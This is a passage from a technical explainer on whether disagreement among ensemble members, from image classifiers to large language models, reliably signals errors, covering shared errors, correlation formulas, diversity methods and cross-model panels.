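6. Ask how many independent tests support each rate. If a detector catches all of n unfamiliar inputs, its true miss rate could still be about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect result on 300 inputs is therefore compatible with missing 1%, and it applies only to inputs of that kind. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 1 in 36,000 takes about 108,000 independent familiar frames without a single alarm. Consecutive video frames are too similar to count as independent.

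7. Repeat the test whenever the training data, the number of members or the uncertainty measure changes, because any of these can shift the scores relative to the threshold.

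## Why the members can agree and all be wrong

On input C, all three members of the vehicle's ensemble gave an obstacle a probability of 0.01, and all three were wrong. An error that every member makes on the same input is a shared error. The members learned from the same frames with the same architecture and loss, so they often generalize to new inputs in the same way.

### How separate networks extrapolate alike

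A network with ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond the last corner it continues in a straight line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) review earlier proofs of this behaviour and its consequences in *Exactness at Inference*.

Suppose three members learn y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 4. Each fits the curve closely with straight pieces up to x = 4 and extends its last piece beyond that. If the last pieces start on the curve at x = 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 and meet it again at x = 4, their slopes are 7.4, 7.5 and 7.6. At x = 10 the members predict 60.4, 61.0 and 61.6, but the right answer is 100. The predictions differ by at most 1.2, although each is about 39 too low.

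In a classifier, the softmax can hide even the differences that remain between the members. Suppose that at some distance from the training data, the members' scores for "clear" exceed their scores for "obstacle" by 1, 1.5 and 2. The probabilities of an obstacle are then 0.27, 0.18 and 0.12. If the gaps grow in proportion to distance, they are 5, 7.5 and 10 at five times the distance, and the probabilities are 0.007, 0.0006 and 0.00005. The probabilities are now almost identical, even though the gaps differ more than before.

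Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. For 56.3% of the distant test points, recovering the exact rule from the training data would be enough to determine the answer, but the ensembles were confidently wrong on those points.

Members can also share a shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain. A network can score well by detecting the drain, but it will then miss untreated patients. Training tends to produce networks that use the simplest feature that works, whatever the random start, so every member may learn to detect the drain.

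### What correlated members are worth

A simple model shows how much a shared error costs. Write the error of member m as

e_m = c + u_m

where c is the same for all members and u_m belongs to member m alone. Let each member's error have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. Then c has variance ρ and each u_m has variance 1 − ρ. Averaging M members leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by M:

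variance of the mean's error = ρ + (1 − ρ) / M

If disagreement is the average squared distance of the members from their mean, c cancels out of it:

expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)(M − 1) / M

The effective number of members is how many members with unrelated errors would give an equally good average:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies these formulas to groups of models that grade other models' answers, but the formulas hold for any predictors. With five members and a correlation of 0.6, the mean's error variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, the expected disagreement is 0.32, and the effective number of members is about 1.5. Ten members lower the variance only to 0.64, and no number of members can bring it below 0.60.

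| Correlation, five members | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

The two middle columns always add up to 1, for the same reason that averaging lowered the Brier score by exactly the variance among the forecasts. On any input, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their disagreement. Their average squared error is therefore at least as large as their disagreement, but when they disagree little, their mean could still be close to the truth or far from it.

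In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) use the log-loss version of this identity to split the members' average error into a part the members share and a part that averaging removes, and disagreement measures only the part that averaging removes.

These formulas describe averages over many inputs, but an alarm has to pick out individual inputs. If c and the u_m are independent, follow bell curves and have the same variances on every input, the disagreement on an input carries no information about the mean's error there. Disagreement becomes useful when the individual errors spread out on the same inputs where the mean gets worse. If the variances of c and the u_m grow in proportion, the mean's expected squared error stays at 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, times the expected disagreement. But if an unfamiliar input raises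 only the variance of c, from 0.6 to 6, the mean's expected squared error rises from 0.68 to 6.08 while the expected disagreement stays at 0.32.

### Why the outputs cannot reveal a shared error

A better formula for disagreement would not solve this. The three members put an obstacle at 17, 20 and 23 metres. If it is at 20 metres, their errors are −3, 0 and 3. If it is at 35 metres, their errors are −18, −15 and −12. The outputs are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is too, including the width of a credal set. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the outputs unchanged. Finding the error the members share requires a label, another instrument or an assumption about how the errors behave.

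A developer with labeled test data can count shared errors directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines "average wrong agreement" as how often two members choose the same wrong class, averaged over all pairs of members and all test images. For two ten-class classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, this rate would be about 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 / 9) if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. A measured rate of 5% would mean that for half of the images one classifier gets wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer.

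Noisy labels can make unrelated errors look correlated in this check. Suppose the members' errors are unrelated and have a variance of 1, and the reference values contain independent errors that also have a variance of 1. Subtracting the same reference from every output adds the same error to each, so the measured errors have a variance of 2, a covariance of 1 and an apparent correlation of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two references whose errors are unrelated, which rules out two annotators who make the same mistakes. The developer measures one member's errors against the first reference and the other's against the second, so the label noise no longer adds to the covariance.

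### What training does to disagreement

Young proves two results about where an ensemble's disagreement comes from. The first uses a noisy version of the hidden-bit example, in which the label in the unseen region matches the bit 90% of the time. Every member trains on many simulated problems, each with its own hidden bit. In each problem, the member receives uninformative labels from the first region and has to predict a label from the second. The bit is 0 half the time, so 50/50 is the only prediction that minimizes expected log-loss. With enough training, every member makes that prediction and the disagreement vanishes. The epistemic uncertainty stays the same, because training has provided no information about the bit. In an ensemble that represented it faithfully, half of the members would predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

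In Young's experiment, the mutual information of ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. This failure is milder than the one on input C because each member still outputs a probability of one half, so a system that responds to total uncertainty would still stop. But the usual formula would misclassify the uncertainty as noise and give no reason to collect data from the second region.

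The second result covers the opposite case, in which many solutions fit the data perfectly. For instance, a linear model with two weights might have a single training example, with inputs (1, 0) and a target of 1. Training sets the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its initial value, because the second input is zero. For a new input of (1, 3), each member predicts 1 plus three times its initial second weight. If the initial weights have standard deviation α, the members' predictions have standard deviation 3α. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 therefore raises the standard deviation of the predictions from 0.3 to 3, even though the data are the same.

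With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ on the weights, the Bayesian variance for that input would be 9τ², so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². Young tested the general formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members. The measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and it equalled the Bayesian variance only where α equalled τ.

Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of the missing knowledge is right about the size of the disagreement. But in this linear model, with the same prior for every weight, the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by disagreement still gives exactly the same order as the Bayesian calculation.

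Practical ensembles lie between these two cases. Hülskamp and colleagues studied a kind close to the first, in which networks are trained on huge numbers of synthetic tables to make Bayesian predictions for a new table in a single pass. On problems where the researchers could compute a good reference for the intended prediction, the networks came very close to it. Separately trained networks still disagreed somewhat, especially in settings that were rare in training, and using larger models did not remove the disagreement. Averaging the networks improved their predictions. But the remaining disagreement reflects how far training fell short of the best predictor, so it does not provide the missing estimate of what the data leave unknown.

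### Collapse in larger networks

Bayesian reasoning suggests that a larger network should be more uncertain, because it can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested this with ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, and with Monte Carlo dropout. They varied the layer width and the number of training examples. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest.

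Fellaji and Pennerath then used mutual information to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. This worked well for large networks with plenty of data. For large networks with little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that mutual information tended to be lower for house numbers than for the kind of images the networks had trained on. The same happened for small networks with a lot of data, which they could not explain. Few people would use such simple networks for photographs, but an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks had a related problem. With fewer than about a thousand training images, its uncertainty rose as the training set grew.

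*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes that members can agree because each is itself an average of many parts, and averaging hides most of the disagreement between those parts. Suppose individual networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.30. Averages of twelve such networks have a standard deviation of about 0.09, although no network has learned anything new. A wide network may work like an average of many smaller ones, so an ensemble of wide networks would show little disagreement.

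To show the effect directly, Kirsch divided 24 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's average prediction as one member. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers fell sharply and detection slowly got worse. Part of the decline in detection may have occurred because larger groups left fewer members to compare, and two predictions give only a rough measure of disagreement.

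The evidence about single wide networks is more mixed. Kirsch trained ensembles on handwritten digits and found that ensembles of wider networks had less mutual information but about the same accuracy. The AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly, so the scores had shrunk without losing their order, as in Young's linear example. Kirsch also used masks to extract ten different subnetworks from one wide network, and their mutual information was close to that of a trained ensemble. This is consistent with the idea of a hidden ensemble but does not prove it. The entropy of the subnetworks' averaged prediction also detected clothing less well than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

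### Collapse in graph networks

Graph neural networks make predictions for connected objects, such as the atoms of a molecule or the points of a road network. Each layer combines information from an object's neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight data sets.

In earlier image benchmarks, ensembles typically assigned about 20% more probability to test labels than a single network did. With graph networks, the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for predicting numbers. Ensembles of ten networks did no better. On two data sets with deliberately shifted test data, the gain stayed below 3%.

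One task was to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network. The table gives the typical error of the predictions and their average log-loss, which also depends on their stated uncertainty. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Log-loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
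| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than a constant guess, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that its log-loss was much worse. The Bayesian network is the most informative comparison, because its typical error was almost the same as the ensemble's but its log-loss was far lower. The ensemble's predictions should have been more uncertain on this task.

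The members made nearly the same predictions, although training had given them different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged those weights into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which would not happen if the weights were nearly the same.

Their explanation starts from how one member's prediction differs from the ensemble's average. At the labelled points the difference is almost zero, because every member fits the labels. Combining information from neighbours also makes predictions change gradually across the graph, so the difference has to change gradually too. If it can change by at most 0.1 from one point to the next, a point two steps from a label can differ by at most 0.2. Vieira and colleagues turn this into a bound on the total variance among members:

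total variance ≤ (S − S_min) / λ

S is the expected roughness of a member's predictions, where roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring points. S_min is the least roughness possible for predictions that fit the labels, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to labelled ones. This version of the bound assumes the members fit the labels exactly. The bound allows more disagreement on graphs where neighbours tend to have different values, and the ensemble's gain was largest, about 14%, on a data set of that kind. But the bound does not account for how training works, so it cannot explain why the Bayesian network did better with the same type of architecture.

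### The part of the error due to bias

Collapse concerns the variation among trained networks. Jiménez and colleagues argue that even a perfect measurement of that variation would be incomplete. For squared error, a prediction's expected loss has three parts:

expected loss = noise + bias² + variance

The bias is the difference between the truth and the average prediction over all possible training sets and random starts. Suppose the true value at some input is 1.0, with no noise, and trained networks predict 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.0025, but comparing members can reveal only the variance.

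A network can be biased even when it is flexible enough to represent the true function, because finite data and penalties such as weight decay make training favour smoother functions. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a curve that varies steeply on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Their ensemble smoothed over the steep part and estimated low epistemic uncertainty and high noise there, because the members' predicted variances included the squared bias.

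On familiar data, the total uncertainty may therefore be about right even if its parts are mislabeled. But the members have had no errors on unfamiliar inputs from which to learn a larger variance, so the bias can be missing from both parts, and therefore from the total.

The ensemble did not fully capture even the variance. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new data sets from the known source and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's spread was smaller than the variation across all these networks, as one would expect from a method that varies only the random start. Every other method they tested also underestimated this variation, which itself excludes the bias that all these networks share.

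They advise checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. By the identity above, disagreement is a lower bound on the members' average squared error when there is no noise. But it is not a lower bound on Bayesian uncertainty, since Young's second result shows that large initial weights can push disagreement far too high.

### Making the members differ

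Forcing the members apart does not remove a bias they share. *Repulsive ensembles* add a term to training that pushes members apart. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) used a repulsive ensemble to predict amplitudes, quantities that determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. Members with a single small hidden layer all tended to predict values too high, and so did their average. Larger members, trained ten times as long, had almost no bias. The paper attributes the difference to network size, although the longer training may also have helped.

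#### Diversity penalties

A more common approach rewards disagreement in the loss:

average loss of the members − strength × disagreement

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested four versions of this idea in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), training 574 ensembles. Rewarding disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 cases with small networks. With large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 cases and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.49% accurate with ordinary training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one.

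Large networks are already right and confident about most images, so they can disagree about those images only if some of the networks get worse. Suppose three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.86 and its log-loss rises from 0.01 to 0.15. The penalty also acts on training images, so it does not directly require the members to differ on an unknown obstacle.

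#### Different architectures, data and sensors

Mixing architectures avoids this drawback. Abe and colleagues built more than a thousand ensembles of four networks from a pool of existing designs. When the members were equally good, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one design. Choosing stronger members helped much more, even though stronger networks agreed more often. The experiments measured the quality of the averaged prediction, not whether disagreement in a mixed ensemble gives a better warning, so a developer who mainly wants a warning might still prefer a mixed ensemble.

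*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured how different such models are, using 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 across families. By the equal-correlation formula, five members would count as 1.4 independent ones within a family and 1.6 across families. By another measure, all 17 models together counted as fewer than three independent voters. Some of the correlation may reflect questions that are hard for every model, but the result still suggests that downloading models from different developers is not a reliable way to get independent errors.

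Training members on data with different content should help more than training them on different samples of the same data. Data from another city might include the obstacle missing from the vehicle's own frames. A member that uses radar instead of a camera would not depend on the same visual features, but it can still share other errors, such as those caused by a labelling rule that never counted a certain object as an obstacle.

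#### Training on unlabelled unfamiliar data

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, asks for differences where they matter. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the new situation. One network has several output heads, which play the part of members:

1. Train every head to predict the labels on the training data.
2. On the unlabelled examples, make the heads' predictions as statistically independent as possible, by penalizing the mutual information between each pair.
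3. Optionally, keep each head's predicted share of each class close to a chosen value, so that no head gives the same answer for everything.
4. Label a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

The second step requires independence because one head could disagree with another by giving the opposite of every answer while still relying on the same feature.

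In one test, all the waterbirds in the training photographs appeared in front of water and all the landbirds in front of land, so a network could label the photographs correctly using either the bird or the background. On the worst combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate. Using extra labels to choose between the two raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned to use the background. DivDis reached 82.4%. Lee and colleagues also tested it on tissue images from a new hospital, where it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods.

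These tests measured the accuracy of the chosen head. The method has further limits as an alarm. The developer needs examples of the new situation, though not their labels, and nobody has frames of an obstacle that has never appeared. If only one rule fits the training data, the heads will not learn different rules. The loss itself also causes some of the disagreement on the unlabelled examples, so a developer would have to set any alarm threshold on separate data.

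### When disagreement should still work

An ensemble should disagree about an unfamiliar input if different rules fit the training data, those rules give clearly different answers for that input, and separate training runs find more than one of them. All three conditions held for Fort and colleagues' networks on the house-number photographs. The third failed for the bird photographs, because ordinary training found only the background rule.

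Disagreement can also reveal errors in comparisons better than errors in absolute values. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that simulate people's answers to questions in different countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and about two thirds of that was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's result from another's cancels this constant error. Disagreement identified bad estimates of these differences with an AUROC of 0.87, which was 0.16 higher than for absolute values. This does not help a vehicle that needs to know whether an obstacle is ahead, because it needs an absolute value rather than a comparison.

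Tangsali and colleagues stress that developers must check by experiment whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. One way is to collect labelled samples of each expected shift and divide the squared error of the members' mean prediction by their disagreement. In the equal-correlation model, this ratio was about 2.1 on ordinary inputs and 19 on inputs where only the shared error grew. A similar ratio across shifts supports using one threshold for them all. A sharp rise reveals a shared error that the threshold would miss, though only for the kinds of shift sampled.

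## Disagreement among large language models

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it is a classifier with a very large number of classes. In principle, an ensemble of language models works like an ensemble of image classifiers.

Few developers can afford to train a large model several times from different random starts. The output is also free text, so two models can give the same answer in different words. Because one model can answer the same question differently each time, users can easily mistake its repeated answers for answers from several models.

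### Sampling one model

In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, a standard measure for a single model. The user samples several answers to a question, for example ten, and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, which a smaller language model can judge. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares. If six answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia and four name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, however the answers are worded. If all ten name Sydney, it is zero, even though the answer is wrong.

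All ten samples come from the same weights, so they estimate the entropy of one member's prediction, which the usual formula counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If the model wrongly gives Sydney a probability of 99%, a thousand samples will only estimate that 99% more precisely. Comparing the model with others might reveal the error, if they do not share it.

### How much of the error disagreement can reveal

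Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of language models' error shows up as disagreement. They split the average log-loss on the next token into two parts. The irreducible loss, E, is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. It corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The reducible loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's.

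They treat the reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty, provided the model is calibrated. To check calibration, they fitted a simple correction to the predictions of 45 published models. The correction lowered the log-loss by less than 0.34% for every model, but there may still be errors that it could not fix.

For an ensemble, the members' average reducible loss has two parts:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

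We can observe the first part because it equals the members' disagreement. The second part is what remains after combining the members, including every error they share, so we cannot observe it from their disagreement. The formula is another version of the identity that splits the members' average error into a shared part and a part that averaging removes.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the members by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each class and rescaling the means to add up to one. The disagreement on an input is the negative logarithm of the sum before rescaling, which can be computed without knowing the right answer. On the vehicle's input B, the members gave an obstacle probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. The geometric mean is 0.287 for each class, so the sum is 0.575 and the disagreement is 0.55 nats. On inputs A and C, the sum is 1, so the disagreement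 is zero.

#### Disagreement falls with size, but error falls faster

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 groups of published models, whose members had 7 million to 671 billion parameters each. In some groups the members differed only in the random seed, while other groups mixed releases, training data or architectures. They also trained their own small models that predict text one character at a time.

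Disagreement fell roughly as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible part of the error fell faster, with exponents from 0.17 to 0.33, so the visible share grew.

Disagreement lasted longest on tokens that were hard to predict, which may explain why it fell so slowly. It changed little with more training data after an early phase, or with more preceding text beyond a short stretch.

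Even with the highest plausible value of E, comparing ensemble members that differed only in their seed revealed only 5% to 15% of the reducible loss. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives shares between 13% and 33%, but no seed ensemble of that size exists to test this.

#### The unknown irreducible loss

The visible share depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. E cannot be higher than the lowest loss any model has achieved on the same text, 0.334 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the lower end of the range, 0.260, by extrapolating how loss falls with size. Their best estimate was 0.317.

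The effect is easy to see in Delphi, a family of models with three seeds at each size. The smallest had an average loss of 0.665 and a disagreement of 0.0309, and the largest had 0.446 and 0.0162. (These disagreement figures include a factor of 3/2, because three members give only two thirds of the benefit of an unlimited number.) Dividing the disagreement by the loss above E gives the visible share:

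| Assumed E | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.204 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share grows with size across the whole estimated range of E, but it would be constant at E = 0.204 and would shrink at lower values. For the other published families, the trend reverses at values of E between 0.14 and 0.20. An E of zero is implausible because it would make text perfectly predictable. Disagreement itself falls with size regardless of E.

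#### Does it pick out the right inputs?

Disagreement that reveals only a small share of the models' error could still be a useful warning if it were largest where the models were most wrong. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the error at each position in a text by treating a stronger model's predictions as the truth. For the largest models they tested in four published families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. For the small character-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

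This partly answers the challenge from Abe and colleagues, who found that disagreement among image classifiers added little information beyond one network's own uncertainty. But the test does not count errors that the stronger model shares with the ensemble.

Disagreement was also higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialized material such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. This would be expected if disagreement detects unfamiliar text, although the models may have seen similar material in training.

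These results concern the next token, not whole answers. After "The capital of Australia is", two models may disagree about whether the next word is "Canberra" or "the" while agreeing on the capital. A visible share of 10% therefore does not mean that disagreement reveals 10% of factual errors.

The same curves predict that, beyond some size, an ensemble will outperform a single model with the same total number of parameters, but most of the measured ensembles did worse than the single model on ordinary text. For two Pythia models trained on the same data, the predicted crossover is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per model, depending on E.

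### Members that share their training

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is late branching. The developer trains one model part of the way, copies it, and continues training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. If b is the amount of shared training data and T the total, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate training, is about

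0.857 × (b / T)^0.445

Two ensemble members that share half of their training disagree about 63% less than two trained separately, and the sharing saves only a quarter of the work of training the pair. Members that share 90% of their training disagree about 82% less.

The 63% is an estimate from the fitted curve, because the measured branches shared 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% or 62.5% of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested branching only on character-level models with up to 170 million parameters, using one original model at each size. The formula is also wrong at the end of training, where it gives a loss of 86% for two copies that are still identical and so cannot disagree.

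Many developers cannot train even part of a large model again, so they use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W + BA

If W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A LoRA ensemble consists of several such adapters, each trained from a different random start on the same frozen model.

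Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their character-level models after 62.5% of the training and trained pairs of low-rank adapters on the remaining data. The adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies that branched at the same point, and 9% to 18% as much as separately trained models. Even when the rank was raised to half the width of the network, the adapters disagreed less than half as much as full copies. The adapters also used different optimizer settings from the full copies, so the low rank may not be the only cause.

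Mühlematter and colleagues had better results with adapters, reporting in 2026 that LoRA ensembles were diverse and well calibrated on classification tasks. They compared these ensembles with networks fine-tuned from one shared model, not with separately pretrained networks. The adapters' predictions may therefore differ usefully on a new task while still reflecting the same facts and misconceptions that the frozen model learned earlier.

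Rewarding disagreement during training raised it by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 in late-branched pairs, but the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit of the added disagreement. Abe and colleagues had found much the same with large image classifiers.

### Asking models from different developers

Since different developers have already trained many language models, a user can build a panel without training anything. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether such a panel can detect confident errors. Their method needs only the text of the answers:

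1. Sample several answers from the model under test and from each model on the panel.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity between pairs of answers.
3. Compute the model's own variation, which is one minus the average similarity among its own answers.
4. Compute the total uncertainty, which is one minus the average similarity between its answers and the panel's.
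5. Subtract the own variation from the total to get the cross-model gap.

A model that always answers "Sydney" has zero variation of its own. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.4 to the panel's answers, the total uncertainty and the gap are both 0.6.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on ten tasks. They computed each score from ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on six of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

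| Task | Own variation | Gap alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

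The total was better than the model's own variation on all ten tasks. The gap was most useful when a model's own answers hardly varied. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, wrong answers had clearly larger gaps than right ones. Some earlier methods would miss these errors because they used a second model only when the first model's uncertainty was high.

Sampling one model more often helped less than using several models. On TriviaQA, raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 moved the average AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.77, while a panel of five models, each answering once, gave 0.89. That is higher than the 0.817 in the main experiment, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the panel did better in both experiments. Panels made from one model with random noise added to its weights helped less than panels of different models.

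The method also raised the AUROC on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

The experiments used only 100 questions per task. On CoQA the models were right at least 93% of the time, so each AUROC there depends on at most seven wrong answers. The method also works poorly when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of an article can differ, for example, so the panel's disagreement is a weak indicator of errors in such cases.

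Hamidieh and colleagues give this as the reason for the weak result on TruthfulQA. Another possible reason is that the questions target popular misconceptions, which all five models may have learned. An experiment with multiple-choice answers, where wording does not matter, favours Hamidieh and colleagues' explanation. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) compared five differently prompted copies of Qwen3.5-27B with a team of three Qwen copies and two copies of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, the share of votes for the winning answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.798 for the Qwen team and 0.881 for the mixed team.

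The mixed team disagreed on fewer of the questions, 49.2% instead of 54.3%, but its disagreements were more informative. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.647 to 0.675, which is within the margin of error for the Qwen team alone. Jiang tried only one mixture, so the gain may depend on the particular models.

### When different models make the same mistake

Models from different developers often learn from much of the same internet text, so they can make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or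 with the same architecture had more errors in common, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

These findings and the growing visible share in larger models can both hold. The visible share concerns the average loss on every token of ordinary text, while these findings concern wrong answers to exam questions. A larger model can have a greater visible share overall even if other models also make the few factual errors that remain. The exam result is more worrying for a warning system, because those remaining errors are the ones it has to catch.

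As with the image-question models in *Hidden Clones*, choosing different developers removes some of the shared error, but not most of it.

### How a consensus forms

Some systems let their answers influence one another before a final vote. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied one that answers multiple-choice medical questions. It samples eight answers from a single model, Qwen3-8B. If they differ, it retrieves medical documents about the disputed points and samples eight new answers, repeating this until all eight agree or it has run eight rounds.

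On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement in the final round separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.512, barely better than guessing. A score based on all the rounds reached 0.696. Its inputs include how many samples agreed at first, how long a minority answer persisted and whether the leading answer changed.

The low figure is largely a result of the stopping rule. Because the system continues until the samples agree, almost every question ends with the same final score. The prompt for later rounds also included an instruction to aim for lower entropy. Agreement in the first round had an AUROC of 0.677, and the entropy of the first-round answers had an AUROC of 0.681. Most of the improvement therefore came from measuring disagreement before the system removed it. Using the rest of the record added about 0.015, and that score also needed labelled answers for training.

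The record doesn't help when all eight samples agree in the first round, because there are no further rounds. This happened on 59% of the MedQA questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

For these cases, Wang and colleagues examined the reasons given for each answer. The reasons for right answers tended to support one another, but this signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.587. They also retrieved documents that argued against the agreed answer and sampled eight new answers with those documents in the prompt. In a version with neutral instructions, the majority answer changed for 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the documents' content mattered.

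Flagging every answer where the majority changed would catch 12 of the 100 wrong answers and raise about 23 false alarms. A finer score reached an AUROC of 0.730 by combining the share of samples that kept the original answer, the agreement between reasons, and the model's own token probabilities. All eight answers came from one model, so the study does not show how often a panel of different models would have been unanimously wrong.

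### What a mixed panel adds

A panel of models can reveal a confident error that only one of them makes, whereas drawing more samples from that model cannot. How often this works depends on the errors the models share. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is confidently wrong on 100, giving the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. A second model is right on 80% of the 1,000 questions, but many of its errors are on the same difficult ones. It is wrong on 70 of those 100 and on 130 of the other 900. When both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on the leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied.

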